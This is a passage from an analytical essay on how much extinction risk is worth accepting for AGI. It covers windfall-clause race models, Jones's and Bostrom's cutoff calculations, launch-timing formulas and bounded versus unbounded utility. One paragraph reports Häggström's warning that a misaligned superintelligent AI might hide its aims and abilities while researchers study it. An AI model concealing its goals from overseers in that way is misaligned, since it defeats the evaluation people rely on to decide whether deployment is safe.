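*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends a model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman to work out how the promise would affect a race. Each firm has a random level of capability and decides how much speed to give up for safety. The fastest firm wins, and its level of safety, between 0 and 1, is the probability that everyone avoids disaster. A firm values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the "enmity" between firms. If the firms know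 each other's capabilities, the leader's best level of safety is its lead over the runner-up divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so firms take the most risk when the race is close and enmity is high.

The main example has two firms, their capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and e is 0.5. The model's formula gives a disaster risk of about 23%. With five firms, the risk would be about 45%.

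A windfall clause narrows the gap between winning and losing, because the donations go to the same causes whoever wins. Suppose the two firms value a donated dollar as much as 60 cents of profit. By the same formula, pledging half the windfall lowers the disaster risk to about 15%. Pledging all of it lowers the risk to zero, because neither firm gains anything by coming first.

Firms can be most willing to sign the strictest clause. Without a clause, each firm in the example has an expected payoff of 0.578. Pledging half the windfall lowers this to 0.575, but pledging all of it raises it to 0.6, because the extra safety is then worth more than the lost profits. Bova and colleagues find that firms are more willing to sign when the race is more dangerous. With enough competitors, a firm would sign even if it would rather see a rival win than give its own winnings away.

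Firms in this model value every additional dollar of profit equally, so the result does not depend on diminishing utility. If a firm's owners cared less and less about each additional billion, giving up the pledged share would matter less to them, and the case for signing would be stronger. The conclusion of zero risk is less believable because it assumes that safety depends entirely on how much speed the winner is willing to give up. A firm that takes every known precaution might still build something it cannot control.

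### Status and power

Bostrom acknowledged in 2014 that if several people each want to be the richest in the world, no prize is large enough to satisfy them all. Drexler replies that growth can end poverty without changing how people rank in wealth. In his example, the billionaires stay on top and build starships, while the global poor have only orbital spacecraft. That should reassure people who fear losing their rank, but not those who want to rise.

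Even a moderate taste for dominance greatly changes the results. If sole control of the world adds one unit of utility to the γ = 2 function, and half of the control adds half a unit, the risk worth taking for everything instead of half rises from 0.014% to 6.3%. One unit is also the most that extra consumption can ever add to life at today's standard. Nearly all of the increase in acceptable risk comes from control, which a larger economy does not make easier to share.

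Bostrom and colleagues think that people's desire for power is usually satiable too. They suggest that most people would rather be certain of running their own life than have a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of power over none. This is plausible for most people, but those who rise to the top of governments and AI companies may be unusually interested in power over others. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler concedes that this motive "remains problematic".

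Some of the demand for power comes from a desire for safety, since a rival with vast resources could use them to attack. Weapons that one country builds for defence can look aggressive to its neighbour, which then arms itself too. Drexler believes that advanced technology could produce defences that threaten nobody, so that unequal wealth would no longer be dangerous. If he is right, the security motive for taking everything disappears. But he does little in the talk or the essay to show how such defences would work, and without them a rival's half of the prize would still be a threat.

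### Broken promises

At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, Ronald Reagan offered to share American missile defence technology with the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev did not believe him, saying the Americans would not even share their milking technology. An agreement to divide the gains from AGI would face a similar problem of credibility. Bova and colleagues note that a winning company might become powerful enough to disrupt the legal proceedings meant to enforce its promise.

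Even small doubts about the promise to share can make it worth taking a much larger risk to seize everything. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the winner breaks the promise and leaves the other side at today's standard of living. With γ = 2, the risk worth taking rises a hundredfold, from 0.014% to 1.4%. With logarithmic utility, it rises from 5.4% to 10.2%. If the chance of a broken promise is 50%, the risk worth taking with γ = 2 is 7.1%. Anyone with that utility function should still refuse a grab that carries a 10% risk of killing everyone, but the margin is no longer large.

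One reply is that a satiable winner has little reason to cheat. With γ = 2, handing over half of a thousandfold prize reduces the winner's total utility by about one seven-thousandth. But with so little utility at stake, a grudge, an ideological quarrel or a fear of future attack could be enough to make the winner keep everything.

Bova and colleagues answer that a clause could take effect only once every competitor has signed, and that firms would rarely want to withdraw after learning who is ahead. But their equations imply that, in the two-firm example with everything pledged, the leader would be better off without the clause whenever its lead exceeds 0.3, which happens about 72% of the time. In most of these cases the leader is far enough ahead to choose full safety anyway, so its withdrawal would mainly end the sharing. The clause therefore has to bind firms before they know their positions.

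Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are more hopeful about governments. They argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, while in a trust dilemma each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to do the same. They reason that a race would increase the risks of war between great powers and of losing control of the AI, so a state that puts its survival first should prefer joint restraint. This makes verification extremely valuable, because evidence that the other side is complying can be enough to change a government's choice. *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* accordingly looks to "assurance tech", tools that let parties confirm that others will uphold an agreement without exposing their secrets.

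However, rivals may keep racing even when they all expect to lose by it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* models firms that, in a market above a certain size, keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Drexler wants experts from rival countries to draft agreements informally, before governments take the prospect seriously, so that a workable plan is ready when governments have to decide. This could help each side predict what the other will do, but it would not enforce anything.

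### Aims that always want more

On some moral views, the second half of the universe is worth as much as the first. A utilitarian who wants as many happy lives as possible can create twice as many with twice the resources. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* adds that digital minds might benefit far more than humans from each unit of resources, partly because there could be so many of them. Someone with such aims belongs in the linear row of the table and would accept a nearly 50% risk of getting nothing to try to get everything instead of half.

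An unequal division can still work if only one side has linear utility. If a contestant with linear utility gets 99% of a thousandfold prize and one with γ = 2 gets 1%, the first would accept a risk of at most 1% to take the rest, and the second at most 1.4%. Under an equal division, the linear contestant would accept a risk of almost 50%. The unequal division gives most of the resources to the side that has a use for them and still makes the other side ten times richer.

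This solution fails if the satiable side objects to what its partner plans to do with the other 99%. It also fails if both sides have linear and incompatible aims. One of them must then receive half or less. With half, it would accept a risk of almost 50% to take everything, and with less it would accept a higher risk.

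## The case for accepting high risk: people now alive will die anyway

The arguments for caution and for sharing depend on extra consumption soon losing its value. Extra years of life may keep their value for much longer. Jones treats longer lives as the main exception to his argument, because a society with bounded utility might accept a risk of extinction for them that it would never accept for wealth.

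### Longer lives in Jones's model

The cutoffs so far are based on a death rate of 1% a year whether or not society adopts AI, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. Jones also considers an AI that halves the death rate to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth, same mortality | 10% growth, mortality halved | Singularity, same mortality | Singularity, mortality halved |
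|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

For γ of 2 or 3, nearly all of the increase comes from longer lives. If AI halved mortality and left growth at the ordinary 2%, the cutoff for γ = 2 would already be 25.8%. Raising growth to 10% adds about three percentage points, and infinite consumption adds little more than one.

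Jones explains that lower mortality is "in the same units" as extinction risk. If ordinary causes kill people at a rate m and AI causes extinction at a rate δ, a person survives T years with probability e^(−(δ+m)T), so only the sum of the two rates matters. With γ = 2, even infinite consumption adds at most one unit of utility to a year a person would have lived anyway, while an extra year of life adds at least six.

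The size of the new cutoffs follows from the effective discount rate, which includes the death rate. Halving mortality lowers the discount rate from 2% to 1.5%. A constant flow of utility is worth its yearly amount divided by this rate, so the future becomes a third more valuable. A risk of up to 25% is then worth taking even if nothing else improves, and the curvature of utility over consumption hardly matters.

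Patience makes society less cautious when AI lengthens lives, although it made society more cautious when AI brought only wealth. Jones lowers the planner's discounting until the effective rate is 0.55% with today's mortality and 0.05% with mortality halved, so the same yearly utility is worth eleven times as much if AI succeeds. The singularity cutoff rises to 91.2% with γ = 2 and 91.0% with γ = 3, compared with 3.1% and 0.9% if AI does not lengthen lives.

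These last figures are less solid than they look because the model holds the birth rate constant. Lower mortality therefore makes the population grow faster forever, and the planner counts the additional people as a benefit. Jones responds by considering a simpler world in which the same number of people are born each year, everybody lives equally long, and nobody discounts the future. Doubling lifespans in that world doubles total welfare, which justifies a risk of up to 50%, still very high but well below 91%.

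The comparison also assumes that without AI the death rate would stay at 1% forever. But a planner patient enough to reach a 90% cutoff cares about centuries in which ordinary medicine would probably improve too. If medicine halved mortality after 50 years without AI, the 91% cutoff would fall to about 22%, by a rough calculation that counts only years of life.

### Risky surgery

Bostrom's argument centres on longevity. He asks us to imagine a patient with advanced coronary artery disease who is expected to live several more months. An operation might kill the patient, but if it succeeds it will bring many more years in better health. He rejects some writers' comparison of building AGI to Russian roulette, because a person who declines to play roulette stays healthy. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, aging and other causes, and everyone now alive will eventually die too unless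 medicine changes radically.

His analysis uses a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. It leaves out someone who will be born in 2100, as well as the loss of all later generations if humanity dies out.

On this view, the simplest question is whether launching AGI now would raise or lower the life expectancy of those alive. Bostrom estimates that the average person has about 40 years left, since global life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He then supposes that a superhuman AI would develop treatments that restore youthful health. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries die at a rate of about 0.07% a year. Someone whose death rate stayed at that level would live another 1,400 years on average, because remaining life expectancy is one divided by the death rate when that rate is constant.

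If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, or when x is below 97.1%. The general condition is

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀),

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after. If life after the launch were twice as good, the cutoff would be 98.6%. If AGI added only 20 years to the average life and left its quality unchanged, the cutoff would be 33.3%.

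If Jones's planner with γ = 2 faced Bostrom's death rates, 2.5% a year without AGI and 0.07% with it, the planner's cutoff at 10% growth would be about 72% instead of 4.9%. Jones and Bostrom therefore disagree less about utility than about how a successful AGI would affect human lifespans.

### Choosing when to launch

A patient may also postpone an operation until surgeons become more skilled. Bostrom adds this option by assuming that safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe by a fixed percentage each year. Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. If the launch takes place at time t, expected remaining years of life are

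(1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁.

The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is what they gain afterwards, multiplied by the probability that they are still alive and that the launch succeeds. Here p₀ is the risk of launching today and r is the continuous rate at which safety research reduces it. The best moment to launch comes when the risk has fallen to

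(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

Every year of delay carries a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch. It also removes a fixed fraction of the remaining launch risk, so each further year of delay helps less. If research lowers the risk by 10% a year, people should wait until it is down to 18.6%. That takes about eight months if the risk starts at 20% and 9.4 years if it starts at 50%. If it starts at 5%, they should launch at once.

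Slower research generally means launching at a higher risk. If research lowers the risk by only 1% a year, the threshold for launching is 69%, because most people would die before the launch became much safer. From a starting risk of 80%, the best delay is 14.3 years. Bostrom's table also lists 14.3 years for a starting risk of 95%, but the formula gives about 31. Very fast research also shortens the wait, because a short delay then removes most of the risk.

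In the model so far, the thousandth year of life is worth as much as the coming year. Bostrom therefore discounts future years at 3% a year, makes life after AGI twice as good as life today, and gives people a concave utility function over discounted years of life. The function is the same CRRA type as before, without the constant, but applied to length of life instead of consumption. Its γ is 0.26, a typical value in health economics studies of how people trade longer lives against shorter ones. The delays below are for safety research that lowers the risk by 10% a year.

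| Assumptions (each row keeps those above it) | Cutoff if the choice is now or never | Delay from a 20% risk | Delay from a 50% risk | Risk at launch after starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 97.1% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 18.6% |
| 3% discounting | 44.2% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.1% |
| Life after AGI is twice as good | 72.1% | none | 6.7 years | 24.7% |
| Concave utility, γ = 0.26 | 61.1% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 20.6% |

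The delays and the last figure for risk at launch come from Bostrom. The now-or-never cutoffs below the first row are not in the paper but follow from its formulas.

Discounting has by far the largest effect on the now-or-never choice. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 undiscounted years, while the 40 years that people already expect are worth about 18. The prize is then less than twice as good as the status quo instead of 35 times as good. The acceptable risk of 97% therefore assumes that people care about their lives in the year 3000 as much as about next year.

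When waiting is possible, a better life after AGI has a limited effect on how much risk is worth accepting, because it increases both what people lose by waiting and what they lose if AGI kills them. Even if that life were infinitely good, someone who discounts at 3% should still wait while the risk is above 34%, provided that research lowers the risk by 10% a year.

### Reaching AGI quickly and pausing before deployment

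Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once AGI exists. Until then, researchers can only study weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. With AGI available, they could examine it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. The easiest improvements would come early, and progress would then slow.

In one of his scenarios, research lowers the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI becomes available, 25% for the next year, 5% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on. With discounting, better lives and γ = 0.26, the best pause is 3.6 months if the starting risk is 5%, and 1.3 years if it is 20% or 50%. A pause of 1.3 years cuts the risk by almost half, so a starting risk of 50% would still be about 26% at launch.

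In this model, faster development can be better even when the danger is large. Suppose that AGI is ten years away, that launching it today would carry a 50% risk, and that research lowers the risk by 5% a year. If society cannot change the date, it should pause for 1.3 years when AGI arrives, and the risk at launch would be about 16%. If it could have AGI immediately, Bostrom calculates that it should do so and then pause for the same 1.3 years, although the risk at launch would be about 26%. The risk is ten percentage points higher, but AGI is launched ten years sooner, and about 22% of the people in the model would otherwise have died during those years.

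He summarizes this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The rates of progress are invented, however, and the case for hurrying depends on the burst of progress once the system exists. In a passage about another author in *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligent AI may recognize its situation and hide its aims and abilities. If it did, researchers could learn less from studying the finished system than the scenario assumes, and they might not notice.

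Bostrom also models safety tests. The developers consider seven values for the initial risk, ranging from 1% to 99%, equally likely. They run a new test each time research has lowered the risk by a further 20%, and the system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. In the scenario above, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. The improvement is small because a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone passes such a test four times out of five.

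A pause can also go wrong. Development might move to secret or military programmes, or better hardware might accumulate and make later progress more abrupt. A temporary ban might become permanent. Bostrom sees fewer of these problems if the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, but he notes that current leads are only a few months. A developer that paused for 1.3 years would probably lose its lead unless competitors stopped too.

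### How the value of life grows with its length

A γ of 0.26 is much lower than the values of 2 or 3 that produce caution about consumption. It comes from estimates in which the utility of a lifespan rises as its length raised to a power between 0.65 and 0.85, which corresponds to a γ between 0.15 and 0.35. To see how much the choice of γ matters, we can return to the launch-or-never case without discounting and treat 40 and 1,400 years as certain lifespans. The figures that follow are not Bostrom's.

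| Utility of remaining years | Highest risk of immediate death worth taking for 80 years instead of 40 | For 1,400 years | For 14,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| years (linear) | 50% | 97.1% | 99.7% |
| years^0.74 (γ = 0.26) | 40% | 92.8% | 98.7% |
| 1 − exp(−years/100) | 40% | 67.0% | 67.0% |
| 1 − exp(−years/30) | 21% | 26.4% | 26.4% |

The concave function lowers the cutoff for 1,400 years only slightly, from 97% to 93%. With a γ of 0.35, the top of the estimated range, the cutoff is 90%. The bounded functions give much lower cutoffs. Under 1 − exp(−years/30), someone with 40 years left has 74% of the maximum possible utility, so they should refuse a risk above 26% even for immortality.

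A person with either of the functions in the two middle rows would accept a 40% risk of death to double their remaining 40 years. A study that offered only this choice could not distinguish the two people, yet one would accept a 93% risk for 1,400 years and the other only 67%. Nobody has had to choose between a century and a millennium of life, so evidence about ordinary lifespans cannot settle which function is right for very long ones. Bostrom notes that power functions usually fit the health data better than exponential ones, but a good fit over a few decades is little evidence of a good fit over several centuries.

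He tests a bounded function, 1 − exp(−0.004x), where x is the number of discounted years adjusted for quality. It gives delays broadly similar to those of the concave function, as expected, because its ceiling is far away. With 3% discounting and doubled quality, a successful launch is worth about 65 of these years, which gives only 23% of the function's maximum utility. In a now-or-never choice, the bounded function gives a higher cutoff than the concave one, 69% instead of 61%. The test therefore doesn't show what people should do if the ceiling is close.

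Discounting future years also puts a ceiling on the value of a lifespan. The function 1 − exp(−years/30) gives, up to scale, the value of a lifespan to someone who discounts future years at 3.3% (one-thirtieth) a year. Someone this impatient would therefore make the same choices among these gambles as someone who thinks that a few decades are nearly enough. The 26% in the table is lower than the 44% from discounting in Bostrom's model mainly because he assumes a constant death rate, under which someone with an average of 40 years left may well die much sooner. With his death rates, the function in the last row gives a cutoff of about 42%.

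It also matters which years we count. His functions are based on remaining years, so someone who dies at launch has zero. For γ of 1 or more, zero years would have a utility of minus infinity, and no risk of immediate death would be worth taking. If we count a whole lifetime instead, a 33-year-old who dies today has had 33 years, and even with γ = 2, a risk of death of up to 44% is worth accepting for the chance to live to age 1,433 instead of 73. We therefore can't simply apply a value of γ from studies of income to lifespans.

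Bostrom discusses a philosophical version of a nearby ceiling, the "full cup" view, on which dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond that age does not make a person significantly better off. He accepts that this view would justify delaying AGI much longer, since success would bring much less benefit and the young would have their normal lifespan to lose. But he thinks people find the view attractive because old age now brings illness, loneliness and loss of independence. He sees no reason why years after 70 should lose their value if AGI restored health and friends survived too.

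His evidence is a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence against a cutoff at 70, but it does not show that the value of life keeps rising for centuries. A person with little time left would value the next year highly under every function in the table, including the one with the lowest ceiling.

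Even if the value of extra years is bounded, a better quality of life can justify accepting more risk. With utility 1 − exp(−years/30), making every year twice as good raises the cutoff for acceptable risk from 26% to 63%. Under Jones's function with γ = 2, even infinite consumption would make each year at most one-sixth better, which gives a cutoff of 37%. To justify a higher cutoff, one has to believe that AGI would also bring health, freedom from suffering or other benefits not subject to this limit.

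### What success and failure would bring

The models also assume that death rates fall as soon as AGI launches successfully. Bostrom says that treatments discovered shortly before AGI would need clinical trials and then time to reach most of the world. He expects a superintelligence to accelerate medicine enormously, but factories, trials and distribution could still cause delays.

If rejuvenation reached people 20 years after the launch, about 39% of those now alive would die before it arrived, at his rate of 2.5% a year. If all years count equally, this delay would lower the cutoff only from 97% to 95%, because the survivors would still gain so much. The delay would matter more with 3% discounting and no improvement in quality of life, lowering the cutoff from 44% to 21%.

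The cutoff also depends on what medicine could achieve without AGI. If medicine had a one-in-five chance of giving everybody the same 1,400 years, the undiscounted cutoff would fall from 97% to 78%. Bostrom agrees that an anti-aging breakthrough would justify waiting longer. In the scenario with a 50% starting risk, the best pause grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years if mortality drops to the post-AGI level before AGI arrives, and to 14.9 years if the discount rate is also halved to 1.5%. But he treats this as a separate case and does not estimate how likely it is. His main results therefore apply to a world where AGI is the only route to a much longer life, and anyone who expects more from ordinary biology or narrower AI tools should be more willing to wait.

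Bostrom observes that a misaligned superintelligence might leave some people alive, in which case society could tolerate a higher probability of misalignment than of extinction. But the survivors might live in conditions worse than death. If failure were on average as bad as 1,400 years of good life are good, the cutoff would be 49% instead of 97%.

### People who do not yet exist

The argument's most important omission is future generations, and it is deliberate. Häggström, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, finds this striking from a philosopher known for defending their interests. He calls the explicit restriction to existing people a "deniability clause". He argues that readers may take away a recommendation to hurry, while the author can defend himself by saying he only worked out what one moral view implies.

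Bostrom says that a judgement about the best timeline overall would have to include factors he leaves aside, and that his analysis alone supports no particular policy. He also cites his 2003 work, which showed that even very long delays can be best from an impersonal point of view if they reduce existential risk. In answer to critics, he has added that he does not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but regards it as one component of a more plausible view. He also points out that governments spend far more on living citizens than on distant generations. These are fair replies to the charge that he hides his person-affecting assumption, but the paper still ends with practical advice that changes if future people count even moderately.

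Suppose that humanity's continued existence is worth as much as another 14,000 years of life for each person now living, ten times what a successful launch would give them, and that humanity would survive equally long without AGI. If the choice is now or never, the highest acceptable risk then falls from 97% to 8.8%. If society can wait and research lowers the risk by 10% a year, the best delay from a starting risk of 20% rises from eight months to about 28 years, by which time the risk is about 1.1%. The 28-year figure assumes that waiting does not harm future generations, which would be wrong if other dangers threatened them in the meantime.

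Bostrom writes in a footnote that his risk of doom can also stand for the expected fraction of the population that dies. The simple model therefore gives the same score to a 97% chance that everyone dies and to the certain death of 97% of people so that the remaining 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option appalling, but for anyone who cares at all about humanity's future, the first is worse, because it will probably leave nobody alive.

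He replies that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. He also thinks that selecting people to kill may differ morally from allowing a technology to develop, even when the expected numbers match. That distinction may well matter, but it comes from outside the model, and other such considerations could equally count against the launch.

### What living people want

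People alive today can care about future people even if the calculation leaves future people out. Häggström says that he cares about future generations and that the analysis has no room for this preference. Bostrom does consider concern for others, but only for others who already exist. He expects its effects roughly to cancel, because grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake and the young may want an earlier one for their parents' sake. The wish for humanity to continue favours only caution, so no opposite effect cancels it.

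Häggström also doubts that these numbers reflect what ordinary people want. He imagines asking the average person what probability of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, and he expects bewilderment rather than an answer of 95%, 20% or even 1%. This is a guess, not a survey finding, and people's first reactions to unfamiliar medical advances can change. Still, the person-affecting view is justified by the interests of living people, so it would be awkward if most of them did not want what it recommends.

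The surgery analogy is weakest on consent. A surgeon operates on a patient who has agreed, whereas an AGI launch would put everyone at risk, whether or not they had agreed. Häggström objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches AGI, though he does not ask for unanimity, which would amount to a ban.

Bostrom points out that people who are poor, sick or miserable have less to lose and should generally prefer an earlier launch than those who are comfortable and secure, and that age divides people in a similar way. He adds that a policy giving priority to the worst off would favour launching sooner. So no single level of risk is right for everyone, even if each person considers only their own life. A patient can choose an operation without forcing it on the others in the ward, but a launch that could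 kill everyone would also endanger people who would rather wait.

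## Is utility bounded for a prize this large?

People who would accept very different risks for AGI may want different things from it. One contestant might want a richer life, another power over other people, and a third the means to carry out a moral plan for the future. A person who has almost all the consumption they could use may still want much more power, or many more happy lives in the universe, so we have to ask whether utility is bounded for each aim separately.

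### What ordinary choices reveal about gamma

Under the CRRA function, utility from personal consumption has a ceiling if γ is above 1. Nobody has chosen between an ordinary life and a gamble on a thousandfold income, so economists infer γ from how people work, save and protect themselves.

Raj Chetty (2006), in *A New Method of Estimating Risk Aversion*, estimated γ from how people's working hours respond to pay. If extra money quickly lost its value, a pay rise would make people work much less, because they would soon have nearly all the income they cared about. Chetty's average estimate across 33 studies of labour supply was about 1. A γ above 2 would require pay rises to reduce work more sharply than any of those studies found.

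Saving behaviour can point to much higher values of γ. Someone with a high γ wants to consume about the same amount every year, so a higher interest rate does little to make them postpone spending. Robert Hall (1988), in *Intertemporal Substitution in Consumption*, found that American consumption barely responded to interest rates. He thought the elasticity was unlikely to be much above 0.1, which in a CRRA function means a γ of around 10 or more. Fatih Guvenen (2006), in *Reconciling Conflicting Evidence on the Elasticity of Intertemporal Substitution*, attributed this result largely to households that own no shares. In his model they respond as weakly as Hall found, while wealthier households that own shares respond about ten times as strongly, which corresponds to a γ of about 1.

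*Relative Risk Aversion* (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2022) pooled about a thousand estimates from 92 studies and corrected for journals' preference for striking results. The corrected average estimate was about 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance.

Studies of the value of a statistical life are the most relevant to AGI, because people in them trade money against survival. With Jones's value of life, a 1% rise in income should raise what a person will pay for safety by (γ + 1/6)%. *The Value of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Aldy, 2003) puts the increase at 0.5 to 0.6%, which implies a γ of about 0.4 and no ceiling on utility. *Changes in the Value of Life, 1940–1980* (Costa and Kahn, 2004) followed American workers over four decades and found an increase of 1.5 to 1.7%, which implies a γ of about 1.3 to 1.5 and therefore a ceiling.

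Growiec and Prettner use values of γ from 0.7 to 2, a range they consider wide enough to cover all reasonable estimates. They prefer values above 1 because most of the estimates they cite are above 1. Hall's result, taken literally, is far outside their range, but it would only make their planner more cautious. The low estimate from the value of life is a more serious problem for them because it would make the planner accept more risk. In the simple gamble on a thousandfold prize, the risk cutoff is 94.5% for a γ of 0.4, 14.3% for a γ of 2, and 2.7% for a γ of 7.

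CRRA uses one number to describe both how much a person dislikes uneven consumption over time and how much existential risk humanity should accept. Hall's evidence, for example, is about when people spend their money and involves no danger to anyone. Growiec and Prettner also say it is not obvious that the two attitudes go together, or how differences between people would add up to one attitude for humanity. They call this use of CRRA "uncharted territory" and ask readers to treat their results with caution.

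### From ordinary incomes to a thousandfold gain

A thousandfold increase would raise average American consumption from about $40,000 to $40 million a year. Almost all the evidence on γ comes from people who consume far less than that and are deciding about much smaller changes. The CRRA function extends this evidence to such high consumption by assuming that γ is the same at every level. Economists make this assumption because it is convenient, but Guvenen's explanation suggests that γ may be lower for the rich.

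Suppose that one person has a γ of 2 until their consumption reaches ten times today's average, and a γ of 1 after that. Their utility has no ceiling, but it rises so slowly beyond that point that they would accept a risk of only 18.5% for a thousandfold prize and 25.5% for a millionfold one. To accept a 50% risk, they would need a prize of about 10²³ times today's consumption. A second person has a γ of 1 up to the same point and 2 after it. Their utility has a ceiling, but they would accept a 35.4% risk for the thousandfold prize, almost twice as much as the first person.

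The person with unbounded utility is the more cautious of the two. For a prize of this size, whether the utility curve has a ceiling matters less than how much utility the first tenfold gain adds and how steep the curve still is afterwards. Data on ordinary incomes can help us estimate the first of these but are of very little use for the second.

Such data also can't measure the value of goods that do not exist yet. A king three centuries ago might have had a thousand times an ordinary income and still been unable to buy an antibiotic. The economist Robert Aumann, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, argued in 1977 that a prize need not consist of commodities. It might be an open-ended activity, such as entering a monastery, climbing a mountain or doing research with spectacular results, that brings the winner new sensations. AGI might offer similar experiences, and their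 value might not level off as quickly as the value of more houses and cars. The strongest example is a much longer life, because nobody knows whether its value has a ceiling or how high that ceiling would be.

### Power has a fixed total

If the utility of power depends on one's share of control, it must have a ceiling, because nobody can control more than the whole world. But a larger economy does not bring anyone closer to that ceiling, so a contestant may have almost as much consumption as they could want but very little of the power.

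How much risk such a person would accept depends on how much they value total control of the world compared with being alive. We can add the value of control to the utility function with γ = 2, in which life at today's average consumption has a utility of 6. If control adds one unit, the highest risk of death they would accept to win it along with a thousandfold prize is 25%, up from 14.3% for the prize alone. If control adds six units, as much as being alive, the cutoff is 53.8%.

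Those who already have power have more to lose. A ruler who values total control at six units and already enjoys three of them would accept at most a 30.8% risk to get the rest. But if refusing the gamble meant losing those three units to a rival, the cutoff would return to 53.8%. We can't use the estimates of γ to decide how many units to assign, because they come from people choosing between amounts of money, leisure and safety.

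### Tiny chances of enormous prizes

Some economists think utility must have a ceiling because of the St. Petersburg paradox. Logarithmic utility makes the original game worth only a modest amount, but the paradox returns with Menger's larger payouts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kenneth Arrow concluded in 1970 that a rational person's utility function must be bounded, because only this avoids the paradox.

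His conclusion is closely related to the continuity condition. If a game has infinite expected utility, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of playing it is better than any ordinary good a person could have for certain. No mixture of the game and a catastrophe can be exactly as good as the status quo, because any chance of playing the game makes the mixture infinitely good. For continuity to hold for such games as well as for simple gambles, utility must have an upper bound.

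Peters (2011), in *Menger 1934 revisited*, argues that errors in Menger's mathematics invalidate his conclusion about logarithmic utility. But expected logarithmic utility is infinite when the payouts are e², e⁴, e⁸ and so on. The prize for n tosses has a logarithm of 2^n and a probability of 1/2^n, so each possible number of tosses adds exactly 1 to the total. This calculation leaves out the ticket price, so people can still disagree about what a fair price would be.

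A more practical objection is that nobody could pay such prizes. If the payouts are $10 to the power 2, 4, 8 and so on, as in an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the tenth toss pays $10^1,024. No AGI could produce that much wealth in a universe with fewer than 10^100 atoms. The philosopher Alan Hájek and the psychologist Michael Smithson reply that the expected utility is still infinite if there is any chance, however small, that the offer is genuine. For someone with unbounded utility, physical limits on AGI would therefore resolve the paradox only if that person were completely certain of them.

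*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that a similar problem arises without infinite prizes. In its example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives a 99.9% chance of ten years, and the person agrees. The devil then offers about a 99.8% chance of 100 years, and keeps making offers that each multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 exchanges, the person has less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of getting 10^50,000 years of life, and will almost certainly die that night.

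The argument has three steps:

1. Each ticket is better than the one before, because it offers ten times as much for a tiny increase in risk.
2. If one option is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third.
3. The last ticket is therefore better than the first, although the first gives a year of life for certain and the last gives almost certain death.

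Anyone who finds the third statement absurd has to reject one of the first two. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory "timid" if it rejects the first, so that at some point no increase in the prize can make up for even a slight increase in risk. They call it "reckless" if it accepts the third. An expected utility theory is timid if utility is bounded and reckless if it is unbounded. Rejecting the second statement would mean that a person's preferences could be circular.

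To apply the devil's offer to AGI-sized prizes, suppose he offers consumption instead of years. The first ticket guarantees today's average standard of living, each new ticket offers ten times the consumption of the last, and the holder dies if the ticket fails. The figures below use the three functions introduced earlier and are not from Beckstead and Thomas.

| Utility function | Exchanges accepted out of 50,000 | Consumption on the last ticket (today = 1) | Chance of surviving |
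|---|---|---|---|
| u = 5 + c (linear) | 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10²¹ |
| u = 6 + ln c (logarithmic) | 997 | 10^997 | 37% |
| u = 7 − 1/c (γ = 2) | 3 | 1,000 | 99.7% |

A person with logarithmic utility stops only because the devil's offers grow too slowly. If the devil doubled the number of zeros each time instead of adding one, this person would keep trading too. But no offer, however large, could persuade the person with γ = 2 to make a fourth exchange. Refusing seems sensible for personal consumption, since someone who could live on $40 million a year has little reason to accept even a one-in-a-thousand risk of death to have more.

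### The costs of a ceiling and the costs of having none

Timidity looks less sensible when a ceiling applies to everything good in a life or in the world. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a choice between two coin tosses. In the first, heads brings 10¹⁰ years of happy life and tails brings an hour of misery. In the second, heads brings 10⁸⁰ years of happy life and tails brings an hour and one second of misery. If 10¹⁰ years is already close enough to the ceiling, the extra second of misery outweighs all the additional years and the first toss is better, which few people would accept.

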